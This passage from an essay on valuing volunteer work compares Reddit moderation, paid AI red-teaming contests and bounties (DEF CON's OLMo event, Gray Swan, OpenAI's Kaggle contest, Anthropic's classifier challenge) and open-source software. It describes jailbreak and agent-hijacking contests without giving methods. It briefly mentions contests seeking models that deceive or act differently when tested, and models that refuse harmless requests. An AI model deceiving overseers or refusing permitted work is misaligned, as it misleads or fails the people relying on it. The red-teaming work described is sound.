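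The number of moderators is also uncertain. Reddit had 60,000 daily active moderators in December 2023, according to its IPO filing, as reported by the Deccan Herald. That is nearly three times the study's count, but the two figures use different definitions and are three years apart. If 60,000 people each worked 78 seconds a day, their work would be worth about $9.5 million a year at $20 an hour.

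The work has also changed since 2020. Gilbert, who studies online communities and helps moderate one where historians answer questions, describes the change in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). Her team used to judge whether an answer showed expertise, and since late 2022 it has also had to judge whether a person wrote it. A false accusation of using AI can drive a real expert away.

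### The "labor subsidy"

Li and colleagues wanted to give moderators an estimate of the value of their work to use in bargaining. Volunteers at America Online sued the company in 1999, and in 2015 moderators closed thousands of Reddit communities to the public to protest poor tools and support. The researchers describe unpaid moderation as a "labor subsidy" to a for-profit company, meaning that volunteers do work the company would otherwise have to pay for. They suggest that moderators could ask Reddit to match their hours with engineering work on better tools.

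They also propose that governments introduce a "volunteer-dependence" tax, which officials would assess much as they assess the market value of a house. Governments would also fund independent auditors to collect volunteers' time logs and use them to support collective negotiation. Li made the moral case to Ovide (2022), in *'Unpaid labour' Recognising the work of online volunteers*, by comparing Reddit to a food bank that made money from its volunteers' hours, and doubted that people would come back to such a food bank.

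The $3.4 million estimate may not help the moderators' case. It is small for a company of Reddit's size, and a negotiator for Reddit could cite it as evidence that moderators contribute little. The moderators' power in 2015 came from the traffic Reddit lost while the communities were closed, and that loss has no fixed relation to the wages of people who remove spam. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how much advertising revenue a moderator brings in by removing a harmful post.

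The word "subsidy" also assumes that only Reddit benefits. Reddit hosts the communities for free, and Northwestern University's *Unpaid social media moderators perform labor worth at least $3.4 million* (2022) concedes that this might look like a fair trade. A net figure would subtract what the hosting is worth to moderators and their communities. Moderation also benefits people outside this exchange. *The Gray Area* (2026) cites the researcher Matias, who called moderation "civic labor" because it shapes public discussion for millions of people.

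Reddit itself has used the logs to measure contributions. When it went public in 2024, it gave some users priority access to shares, and KQED reported that it ranked moderators partly by how many "moderator actions" they had taken. The access let them buy shares at the offer price but was not payment for their work.

The argument also applies fairly well to AI testing. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) quotes a definition of data labour as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation", and includes content moderation under it. Publishing a jailbreak would qualify if a developer used it to train the next model to refuse. But a volunteer who tests an open-weight model has less bargaining power than a moderator, because the developer can use any public findings and rarely depends on any one tester to keep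 its product running.

### Could Reddit hire replacements?

Li and colleagues doubt that Reddit could fully replace its volunteers, because moderators have close ties to their communities and know how those communities work. But some teams wanted paid moderators to help them, so the researchers suggest studying how paid and volunteer moderators could work together.

Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, told Pringle in November 2026 that moderators probably wouldn't accept jobs with the company, because they value being able to set their own rules. Wong has an obvious interest in believing this, but it is plausible. If a community's independence is part of what its moderators provide, then staff who enforce a company rulebook provide a different service, and the estimate fails Shabman and Batie's requirement that the substitute be equivalent.

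The substitute must also be the cheapest available, which for routine removals may no longer be a person. In August 2026 Reddit opened its Rules Hub tool to all new communities after testing it in more than 700. *Reddit lance un hub IA pour aider les modérateurs* (Loupia, 2026) explains that Reddit's older automatic moderator matched keywords, whereas the new tool uses a large language model to interpret what a rule is meant to achieve. If the tool handles simple cases as well as a volunteer does, the cost of replacing the time volunteers spend on them falls to the cost of running the model. The freelancer's $20 would then apply only to cases that need a person, where the logs are most likely to undercount the time.

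### Later uses of the method

Nobody appears to have published a new estimate for Reddit or a detailed critique of the old one. *The Gray Area*, a study of disagreements between moderators, repeated the $3.4 million and 2.8% figures in January 2026.

*Dazed & Confused* (2023) makes a similar calculation for reCAPTCHA, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. It estimates that people have spent 819 million hours solving them and values this time at $6.1 billion in "free wages". The calculation assumes a US federal minimum wage of $7.50 an hour; at the actual rate of $7.25, the total would be $5.9 billion. Hardly any of this work is volunteering, because people solve the puzzles to get to pages they can't reach otherwise. The total also isn't evidence that anyone would have paid $6 billion to have the puzzles solved.

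Li and colleagues hoped others would apply their method to product reviews, answers on question-and-answer sites and feedback on "intelligent models' output". Such feedback is close to safety testing. Researchers would recruit a reasonably representative group of volunteers, infer their hours from logs and find public measures of activity that predict those hours. They would then use these measures to estimate the hours of all volunteers and multiply the total by the pay for similar work.

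Four features of Reddit made this possible, and testing of open-weight models shares them only in part.

| Feature of Reddit moderation | Does open-weight testing share it? |
|---|---|
| The site logs every action taken with its tools | Rarely: contest platforms can log attempts, but tests on a home computer leave no central record |
| Moderators repeat a limited set of short tasks | Partly: sending prompts is repetitive, but designing an attack or a benchmark is not |
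| Paid workers have similar duties | Partly: companies hire red-teamers, but their jobs and pay vary widely |
| One company receives much of the benefit | No: the benefit is spread among developers, deployers and users |

The method would transfer most easily to a game such as RedTeam Arena, where the operator could time each round and count the players. It would work badly for the nurse in Manila, because the only public trace of her twenty hours is a single post. Under the Reddit study's rules, that post would count as an isolated action and be assigned the median time for posting.

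## The case for pricing each finding: bounties and prizes

A single post is a poor record of the nurse's twenty hours but a complete record of what she found. It may therefore make more sense to price the finding than the time. The formula resembles the one for wages:

V = Σ (nⱼ × pⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of findings of type j and pⱼ is what a buyer pays for one. Nobody has to count hours. But somebody does have to decide what counts as a finding and locate a buyer whose price is relevant, and both turn out to be difficult.

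### Why price results

People who pay for safety testing usually want to learn about flaws, and hours worked are a poor guide to how many flaws a tester will find. A tester may find nothing in one hour and a major flaw in the next.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two attempts to break new filters on one of the company's closed models. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of requests, but nobody found one. Their time would be worth over $108,000 at the US rate of $36.14 an hour, whereas pricing each qualifying finding would give a total of zero.

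Anthropic then let the public attack an improved version for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic judged that only one of them had a clearly universal jailbreak. An hourly wage would have valued the other 335 people's time at the same rate as that of the four who passed.

The logic of national accounts also favours pricing results. Accountants value free services at the cost of labour because there are no sales to measure. If somebody buys similar findings, accountants can use that price instead. A paid bounty also provides the evidence of demand that Shabman and Batie asked for. Pricing each finding avoids counting duplicates. If ten people find the same flaw, it is valued once, whereas a wage-based estimate would include all their hours.

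In theory, the two methods should agree if testers are professionals who work only for money. Suppose a certain kind of flaw takes 100 hours to find on average, including failed searches, and testers could earn $40 an hour elsewhere. A bounty well below $4,000 would drive some testers away, and one well above it would attract more until their extra hours used up the difference. Either way, the total cost of the testers' time would end up close to the bounty. Real contests don't work like this, largely because many entrants have other reasons to take part.

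### The DEF CON test of OLMo

In *To Err is AI* (2024), McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues give the fullest account of pricing findings in an open model. In August 2024 they ran a contest at DEF CON, the hacker conference, to find flaws in OLMo, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 pool.

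A flaw report is a documented argument, with evidence, that a model behaves outside its stated intent or policy. Here the intent was stated in OLMo's model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers made the card's claims too ambitious to be true so that participants would have something to disprove. Judges asked whether the problem was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the card. A successful report could lead to a correction of the card during the event, but any repair to the model would have to wait for the next version.

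Most participants began by looking for jailbreaks, as hackers would, and sent in single prompts that had produced something harmful. Judges had trouble accepting these as flaws because a language model's behaviour is partly random. One claim on the card was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, according to the winner of the prize for best single submission, writing for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

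Even if that claim is true, the model may answer one such question in twenty. Somebody who asks 20 of them would then have a 64% chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.95²⁰), so one bad answer doesn't contradict the card. Twenty bad answers to 200 questions would be much stronger evidence against it, because the expected number is about ten and the chance of getting twenty or more by luck is less than one in 200. The questions would still have to be a fair sample of the kind the card describes, because a tester could pick only those likely to get a bad answer.

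During the first day the organisers introduced two rewards, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. The small bounty kept people motivated, but it also "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks that participants could mass-produce at $50 each. At the end of the day the judges stopped accepting jailbreaks for the $50 reward, though other kinds of single-prompt finding still qualified. A jailbreak now earned $500 if it demonstrated a general failure and nothing otherwise.

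One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the security engineer, was frustrated at first because the judges wouldn't accept single prompts. The $50 reward helped him, but he was frustrated again when jailbreaks stopped qualifying for it. He persisted, won two $500 bounties and then received a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. His total was $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid out. The organisers believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, which would mean that those payments bought his continued effort as well as the findings.

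### The work of judging

McGregor and colleagues describe judging each report as a small peer review. To save time, they gave a full review only to reports that passed some quick checks. They sent most reports back at this first stage because the flaws they described were not significant enough. The most common problem was that a report gave one example of a type of failure the developers already knew about and didn't show that it was systematic. In several other cases, spot checks showed that a participant's argument didn't match the data.

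The judges came from the Allen Institute and its partner, UL Research Institutes, with help from two security companies and from volunteers. Some questions needed a legal specialist. Others had no clear answer, such as whether a reply was harmful when the same information would be fine for a user with innocent motives. Staff also ran what was in effect a help desk, explaining to participants what made a good report.

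This help improved the reports, and one prize went to a finding that the judges had helped to develop. The CSET writer had tested eight prompts that led OLMo to give false information about the law, and the judges replied that the report was close to earning the higher reward but needed 20 prompts. The report later won the prize for best single submission, and the organisers added a warning to the model card that OLMo might give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

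Bounties leave out all of this labour. If each report took one judge half an hour, a purely illustrative figure, judging would have taken 100 hours. At $36.14 an hour, this would have cost about $3,600, almost half of what the organisers paid in bounties. The true cost was probably higher, since many reports went back and forth several times.

Which findings could earn money also depended on what the judges could assess. On the second day, the organisers required reports to be in English because they had struggled to assess those in Japanese and Korean. After that, a serious flaw that appeared only in another language earned nothing, however much it mattered to people who speak that language.

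The 200 reports also did not represent 200 different flaws. While reviewing them, the judges discovered that they had set OLMo's separate safety filter more permissively than they intended. The filter prompted the model to refuse harmful requests instead of blocking them outright. Many of the reports directly or indirectly reflected this one setting, so paying for each report could mean paying repeatedly for the same mistake.

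The event's software recorded every prompt, but McGregor and colleagues don't report how many hours people spent, so anyone basing an estimate on wages has to assume the number of hours.

### Two larger contests

OpenAI offered far more money for flaws in its own open-weight model. It opened a $500,000 contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website, the day it released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The model can run on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so entrants didn't need expensive equipment. According to the news site Turkmenportal, teams of up to five people had 21 days to submit a single entry each. Judges from OpenAI and other laboratories would choose ten winners to receive $50,000 each.

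MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by a Munich research centre whose team did well, reports over 5,900 participants and over 600 teams. Since 600 teams of five would include only 3,000 people, around half of those who signed up probably never submitted anything. Each team could submit only one entry, which prevented the mass production that had troubled the judges at DEF CON but forced teams with several separate findings to choose one or combine them.

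OpenAI asked for new vulnerabilities, including ways a model might deceive people or behave differently when it detects a test. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest but objected that this focus passed over familiar harms, such as misinformation and unhealthy attachments to chatbots. She also warned against neglecting basic weaknesses, including worse performance in some languages. A contest that pays only for novelty pays nothing for further evidence about a known problem, even if the problem is still hurting people.

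In the spring of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and Gray Swan ran a contest with a smaller fund but far more findings. Entrants carried out 62,000 successful attacks for $171,800 in prizes. They tried to get AI agents, which can use software tools as well as chat, to misbehave in any of 44 specified ways. An automated system judged the attempts, and staff from the Institute reviewed appeals.

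Only part of this money went towards testing open-weight models. Gray Swan kept all 22 models anonymous during the contest and later named 15. At least four of those have public weights: two versions of Meta's Llama, Mistral's Pixtral Large and Cohere's Command R. They account for about 16,000 of the successes, or just over a quarter. The seven unnamed models may include other open-weight ones.

### What the prices imply

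Dividing the prize money by the number of entrants or findings gives an implied price for each. The table includes Anthropic's week-long public challenge, even though it targeted a closed model, because it is one of the few contests with an estimate of hours spent.

| Contest | Prize money | Per entrant | Per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, OLMo, 2024 | $7,400 | $15 | $37 per report submitted |
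| UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, 2025 | $171,800 | Unknown (thousands entered) | $2.77 per successful attack |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b, 2025 | $500,000 | About $85 | About $830 per team |
| Anthropic, public challenge, 2025 | $55,000 | $162 | $13,750 per person who passed every level |

The highest price per unit is nearly 5,000 times the lowest. In the Reddit study, by comparison, using the highest wage instead of the lowest multiplied the total by just over four.

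Most of this range comes from differences in the unit. The DEF CON figure of $37 is an average that includes all the reports that earned nothing, and no report earned that amount. The OpenAI figure is per team, whether or not the team found anything worthwhile. The Gray Swan figure is per successful attack. At DEF CON, the same attack would have earned $50 on the first afternoon, but nothing the next morning if it was a jailbreak.

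Even within one contest, the price per finding depends on what counts as a finding. Gray Swan reports that entrants broke every model on all 44 behaviours, which makes 968 combinations of model and behaviour. If each combination counts as one finding, the price rises from $2.77 to about $177. If a finding meant a general weakness that affects many models, there would be far fewer findings and each would cost much more.

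The average also combines models that differ in difficulty. Attacks succeeded in 1.47% of conversations, or about one in 68, with the most resistant model, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They succeeded in about one in 15 with Llama 3.3, the least resistant. A flat price per success would value these successes equally, although each one against the Claude model took more than four times as many attempts on average. The three models that failed most often all have public weights, so a flat price would assign a lot of value to attacks on open models partly because they were easy.

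Prizes weren't proportional to the number of successes either. Five people tied for first place with 924 distinct successes each, but their total prizes ranged from $3,659 to $9,262, or about $4 to $10 per success. The organisers also rewarded speed, being the first to break a particular model in a particular way, and finding models that refused harmless requests.

### Why a prize is not a wage

Anthropic's $55,000 averages about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours, but nobody earned that rate. Four people shared the money and everyone else received nothing. Gray Swan paid 161 people out of thousands, and OpenAI planned to pay ten teams out of more than 600. In OpenAI's contest, tenth place was worth $50,000 more than eleventh, although the two entries may have been almost equally good.

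Hardly anyone would accept an ordinary job on these terms, but people enter contests because they enjoy the work, hope for a large prize or want something besides money. Gray Swan offered its ten best performers fast-tracked job interviews with the company and with the AI Security Institute. At DEF CON, participants could build a reputation on Bugcrowd, a platform that gives hackers with good records access to more bounty programmes. Some teams in OpenAI's contest presented their work at a closing symposium (ndurner, *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*).

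Companies also enter prize contests to advertise. Holistic AI, one of OpenAI's ten winners, sells software for managing AI risks, and it linked its win to that software in a press release. It may have valued the publicity more than the $50,000. Its researchers were presumably on salary while they worked on the entry, in which case they were paid for the work even without the prize.

Sponsors, too, get more than a list of flaws. The laboratories that helped fund the Gray Swan contest received the full set of attacks, which they could use to test future models. They could also compare their products with competitors' and show the public that they took safety seriously. The size of a prize fund doesn't show how much of it paid for each benefit.

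Anthropic announced its prizes two days after its public challenge began, so people who took part before then may not have expected any money. The prizes originally came to $30,000, and Anthropic later added $25,000 for two people whose results hadn't qualified. This nearly doubled the value of the same week's work, as measured by prize money.

Buyers also have good reason to want hours of testing as well as flaws. When 183 people spent over 3,000 hours testing Anthropic's earlier filters and found no universal jailbreak, the company cited the result as evidence that the filters worked. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that an outside bounty programme for Anthropic's Fable 5 had also produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Such a result is informative only because people tried hard, and its value increases with the number of skilled hours behind it, but pricing each finding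 values those hours at zero.

Contests are also getting harder for amateurs to enter. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now able and willing to test leading systems (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Attacks on agents take more technical skill than attacks on chatbots. The company's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without a lot of work to keep people interested. In October 2026 Gray Swan added beginners' challenges, training certificates and a path to paid testing, alongside a contest with $300,000 in prizes. The price of a finding doesn't include the cost of these programs.

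### Bounty rates in 2026

A standing bounty is closer to a market price than a contest prize is, because the company commits to paying for a certain kind of flaw whenever anyone finds it. The bounty programmes for closed models publish maximum rewards.

| Programme | What it pays for | Maximum for one finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak of its safeguards against biological misuse | $50,000 |
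| Anthropic, model safety | A new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed, harmful biological information | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Other harmful failures, such as an attacker taking control of a user's agent | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, security | Conventional security flaws in its software | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled the biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets rewards on a sliding scale, based on how detailed and accurate the model's harmful answers are, and the company alone decides what qualifies. Both programmes reward techniques that defeat a whole system of safeguards, so their rates can't be used to price an ordinary jailbreak.

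Bounty programmes usually don't pay for ordinary jailbreaks. When OpenAI (2026) opened its public safety programme in March, it excluded general jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. Attacks that hijack an agent had to work at least half the time, and DEF CON similarly did not accept a single success.

Maximum rewards are much larger than typical ones. Arghire reports in SecurityWeek that OpenAI's safety programme pays up to $7,500, with the amount at the company's discretion. The technology news site DIGIT found that the programme's first two rewards averaged $500. OpenAI's separate security programme had paid an average of $590.95 over the previous three months, less than 1% of its $100,000 maximum. Multiplying the number of findings by the advertised maximum would therefore greatly overstate their price.

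Companies can also change the rates suddenly. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, more than quadrupling, on average, the midpoints of its ranges for medium to critical flaws. It also topped up bounties from the previous 30 days. A flaw reported in mid-October could therefore earn several times more than an identical one from September, only because of when OpenAI paid for it.

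To apply any of these rates to volunteers' work, a statistician would have to grade each finding by severity. Conventional software security has widely used severity scales, but when Anthropic proposed one for jailbreaks, it acknowledged that the field had not agreed on a standard. Two statisticians could therefore grade the same jailbreak differently, with one valuing it at $500 and the other at $35,000.

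The buyer of a bounty report usually gets secrecy too. Participants in Anthropic's programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without the company's permission, even after it has fixed the problem. OpenAI's biology programme also requires one. Volunteers who test open-weight models generally publish what they find. A developer might pay less for a public finding because it loses control over the timing and attackers can read the finding, but everyone who runs the model can learn from it. The price of a private report doesn't reflect these drawbacks or that benefit.

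Paying for each report also encourages people to send more of them. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub, a code-sharing site, split its bounty programme into a public and a private scheme after the flood. AI makes it easy to write a plausible report, but somebody still has to check whether the flaw is real. As at DEF CON, extra reports can add much more to the cost of judging than to the number of useful findings.

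### Open-weight developers that pay

IBM is the clearest example of an open-weight developer with a continuing bounty programme. It offered up to $100,000 for jailbreaks of its Granite models (IBM Research, *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*) and has since renewed the offer for the same amount. That amount is the total for all findings, so it isn't comparable with the maximum OpenAI or Anthropic offers for one finding.

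Only researchers invited by HackerOne, a company that runs bounties, can take part in the programme, and they have to attack Granite with its separate safety filter switched on. IBM wants to know about failures in the setup it recommends to businesses, and it uses the results to create training data for later versions. But anyone can download Granite and run it without the filter. A flaw that appears only without the filter may matter to those users, even though IBM wouldn't pay for it.

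A third party may also pay for flaws in models it didn't develop. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI vulnerabilities, covers open-weight models including BLOOM, Command R, Granite and Llama. It excludes some kinds of jailbreak, such as those involving copyright or illegal drugs for Granite. Programmes like this are the most relevant source of prices for volunteer work because payment doesn't depend on whether the developer wants the finding. Most other payments for flaws in open-weight models have come from single events, such as those at DEF CON and on Kaggle.

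The Manila nurse would find it hard to sell her finding to any of these buyers. She didn't use a jailbreak, so IBM's programme wouldn't cover it even if she had an invitation and the model was Granite. OpenAI's contest asked for new kinds of vulnerability, and bad medical advice is a familiar one. The DEF CON judges might have paid $500 for it if she had tested enough prompts and submitted it before they began to require English. Her twenty hours would be worth $723 at $36.14 an hour, whichever language she used.

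## The case for measuring value to users: lessons from open-source software

Multiplying hours by a wage gives a finding's supply-side value, which is what it would cost to produce the finding again once. The nurse's $723 would therefore be the same whether one clinic read her post or a thousand did. A bounty wouldn't reflect most of those readers either. The alternative is to measure the finding's demand-side value, which is what its users would have to spend without it.

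### One finding, many users

A tester can't spend the same day on two companies' chatbots, but if she publishes a result about a model that both companies run, both can use it without leaving less for the other. Economists call such goods nonrival. If it costs $5,000 to discover that a popular model leaks customers' records, the cost stays the same when 200 deployers use the finding instead of one, though the total benefit may be 200 times as large. The same test of a model that nobody runs would also cost $5,000 but wouldn't benefit any users.

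Takhteyev, of the University of California, Berkeley, notes that copyright lets sellers of nonrival goods such as books, music and software make money by excluding people who haven't paid. Copyright works less well for safety findings, because it covers the wording of a report but not the fact that a model recommends the wrong dose. Once that fact is public, anyone can act on it for free. Gaynor, in *Putting a Price Tag on Open Source*, distinguishes the value that open-source developers create from the value they capture as payments or donations. Both open-source developers and volunteer testers often capture little or nothing.

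The value created is hard to measure. Frank Nagle, an economist who studies open-source software, told George Washington University's open-source office in an interview that economists measure things by price and quantity. Open-source software usually has a price of zero, and people copy it so freely that nobody knows the quantity (GW OSPO, *Frank Nagle*, 2025). Volunteer testing has both problems, so his attempt to solve them for software is worth examining in detail.

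### From lines of code to $8.8 trillion

Open-source software is code that anyone may use, change and pass on for free. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) calls it "a global public good", as quoted in *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024). The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, sponsored the research. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) still cited it as a 2024 working paper.

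The researchers began with two sources on the software that companies use. One was a census by the Linux Foundation and a Harvard laboratory. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the census covers open-source code that goes into companies' products. The other was BuiltWith, which scans websites to identify the software behind them and covered nearly nine million sites, according to The Stack, another technology news site.

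The researchers then counted the lines of code in each package, a self-contained piece of software that others can build on. They used COCOMO II, a standard engineering model, to convert the lines into the hours a programmer would need to write the package from scratch. Gaskell's *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source* describes how they priced those hours using pay data from Salary Expert, adjusted for labour costs around the world. The cost of recreating widely used open-source software once, added up across the packages, was $4.15 billion.

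For the demand-side value, they multiplied the cost of each package by the number of companies that use it. In symbols,

S = Σ cₖ

D = Σ (nₖ × cₖ)

where cₖ is the cost of writing package k and nₖ is the number of companies using it. D came to $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much as S. Because both totals use the same costs, this ratio is simply the average number of companies per package, with expensive packages counting for more. Nothing in the calculation measures how much a company benefits. If two packages are equally costly to write and equally popular, they get the same value, even if companies depend on one and could drop the other tomorrow.

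The researchers' best-known claim is that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software didn't exist. They estimated that companies spent $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Adding the $8.8 trillion demand-side estimate brings the total to $12.2 trillion, which is closer to 3.6 times as much. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the demand-side value, depending on assumptions. Even the bottom of that range is more than 600 times the supply-side estimate.

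Both totals omit operating systems, so the researchers consider them too low. Villa (2024) agrees in *Eight triiiiiilllion dollars*, a blog post for the open-source vendor Tidelift, and adds that web browsers seem to be missing too. He cites early work suggesting that Debian, a free operating system, would have cost $1 billion to $2 billion to replicate in 2000.

Lines of code are also a crude measure of work. According to *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024), they leave out maintenance and non-technical labour. They would be nearly useless for safety testing, since a jailbreak that took a week to find may be one sentence long. *Measuring the Cost of Open Source Software Innovation on GitHub* (Santiago Calderón, Guci and colleagues, 2022), a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, found no satisfactory standard method for measuring the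 scope and impact of open-source software.

### Build, buy or do without

The $8.8 trillion would be the cost if every company rebuilt every package it uses, without sharing the work. Whitacre (2024), who ran an open-source funding programme at the software company Sentry, finds this implausible in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*. Whitacre accepts the $4.15 billion but argues that companies without free software would mostly buy what they needed.

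Whitacre's example is curl, a small program for transferring data that probably tens of thousands of companies use. If it weren't free, one company would write it and sell it to the rest, rather than each company writing its own version. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou consider this case in an appendix, where a single firm recreates each package and charges for it. Their estimate then falls from $8.8 trillion to $177 million, a factor of almost 50,000. Whitacre calculates that, on that basis, companies would spend only 0.005% more on software than they do now.

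Whitacre's objection follows the same logic as Shabman and Batie's tests for replacement cost. If a free product disappears, a company loses either the benefit it got from the product or the cost of the cheapest alternative, whichever is smaller. The sum of rebuilding costs is therefore the most that companies would pay to keep the free version. They are unlikely to pay that much, since it is more than two and a half times what they spent on software. Many would share the work of rebuilding or manage without the product.

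The researchers defend their method by saying they had too little data to rely on the market approach. They write in the appendix that the market approach involves many complexities and assumptions, so they put more weight on labour costs and include the $177 million for completeness. Whitacre, who quotes this passage in an email to them, doubts that the market approach needs more assumptions than the labour-cost approach.

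A lack of data is a good reason to distrust the $177 million estimate, but it doesn't make the $8.8 trillion estimate more plausible. The $177 million is only about 4% of the $4.15 billion it would cost to write the software once, so a company that earned that much from all of it would lose most of what it spent. These two figures might cover different packages, or the company might collect $177 million every year. Either way, $177 million is a doubtful substitute for the $8.8 trillion.

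Buyers can also benefit greatly from a product with a low market price. Gaynor points out that a profitable product attracts competitors, who push its price down. A company that pays $10 for a program might lose $10,000 without it. Whitacre's calculation is the better guide to what companies would spend on a replacement if somebody sold one, but it doesn't measure their losses if no replacement were available.

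As with Reddit's moderators, AI can lower the replacement cost without changing the benefit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) examines whether AI coding agents will lead companies to write software they used to buy. A company building for itself can't spread its costs over many customers as a vendor can, but agents make building cheaper. If, for illustration, they cut the cost of writing every package by 90%, the $8.8 trillion would fall to $880 billion. Multiplying the replacement cost by the number of users does not solve this problem.

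Other ways of valuing free goods give equally uncertain results. Villa describes a 2013 study by Band and Gerafi that valued Wikipedia at between $2 billion and $80 billion, depending on whether the method was the cost of rewriting it, what readers would pay to keep it, or what a business with as many users would be worth. Researchers can also ask companies directly. In a survey published by the Linux Foundation (2023), almost two-thirds of companies said the benefits of open-source software clearly exceeded the costs, but this doesn't give an amount.

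### A $5,000 test that helps 200 deployers

Suppose a volunteer runs a safety test that would cost $5,000 to commission, and the published result is useful to 200 deployers. The result's supply-side value is $5,000. If each deployer would otherwise have to run the test, its demand-side value is 200 × $5,000, or $1 million. The table adds two cases between these values, in which 70 deployers care enough to pay something and the result is worth only $50 to each of the other 130. All the numbers are invented.

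| What would happen without the free result | Value of the free result |
|---|---|
| One deployer would pay for the test and publish it | $5,000 |
| 70 deployers would split the cost, and 130 would do without | $5,000 + $6,500 = $11,500 |
| 70 deployers would buy a report for $200 each, and 130 would do without | $14,000 + $6,500 = $20,500 |
| All 200 deployers would run the test separately | $1,000,000 |

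The $5,000 figure is right if somebody else would have run the test and published the result anyway. The volunteer then saves only them the expense, since everyone else would still have read the result for free. This might happen if the model's developer or a large customer needed the answer and had no reason to keep it secret.

The $1 million figure requires much stronger assumptions. Every deployer must want the result enough to spend $5,000 on it, and none can be able to share the test or buy a cheaper report, perhaps because they are competitors or don't know who else runs the model. A market in reports could also fail because any buyer can repeat the finding to others. These obstacles make separate testing a little more plausible than tens of thousands of separate versions of curl, but deployers who can't buy a report are at least as likely to go without the result as to run their own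 test.

The finding must also apply to all 200 systems. Companies can run identical copies of curl, but they often retrain open-weight models on their own data or add filters. A test of the original model may miss a flaw that retraining introduced, or find one that a filter now blocks. *The Customer Is the Builder* similarly notes that somebody still has to choose, adapt and verify free code. If an engineer needs an hour, at $50, to check whether the finding applies, the 130 deployers with little at stake gain nothing.

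Under other conditions, even $1 million would be too low. The clinics that use the nurse's model may never have considered testing it in Tagalog. In that case, her finding doesn't save them the $5,000 cost of a test or the price of a report. If they act on it, its value lies in the harm it prevents, and a single wrong dose could cost far more than $5,000. Most of that benefit would go to patients, who aren't deployers and don't appear in the calculation. A survey of what people would pay for safer advice could include them, though it would have the weaknesses of contingent valuation.

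A published finding, such as a jailbreak, is as nonrival for attackers as it is for deployers, so a full account of its value would subtract the damage attackers do with it.

Demand-side values are also hard to add. A thousand tests worth $1 million each would come to $1 billion, or $5 million for each of the 200 deployers, which few of them would have paid. Once a deployer has seen several tests of the same model, another is usually worth less, especially if it finds the same flaw. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou face the same problem with packages that do similar jobs, because a company that lost one free package could often switch to another.

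### How many companies use open-weight models

A demand-side estimate for safety testing would need the number of deployers of each model. BuiltWith can detect much of the software behind a website by scanning it, but such a scan may miss a language model running on a company's own servers. Surveys give a rough idea. A Linux Foundation review commissioned by Meta found that about 63% of companies actively use open models, according to a summary by PyTorch, an open-source AI project.

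The most detailed recent evidence comes from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which reported in November 2026 that Chinese open-weight models are widely used in the American economy, but that much of the use is "hard to track". Someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. The committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so they had reason to emphasise how far the models have spread.

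Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how much they use the models.

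The third company, Anysphere, based the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a model from China's Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. Until then, Cursor's customers had no reason to look up safety findings about that model, even though some might have applied to the tool they were using. The chairmen proposed an "AI bill of materials" to help buyers trace what is inside a product.

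Downloads are easier to count than deployers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the House report's figure that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository. But a company can serve millions of customers from one download, and a researcher may download fifty models without deploying any. Even an exact count of companies would give Airbnb, with 80,000 exchanges a day, the same weight as a clinic with twelve.

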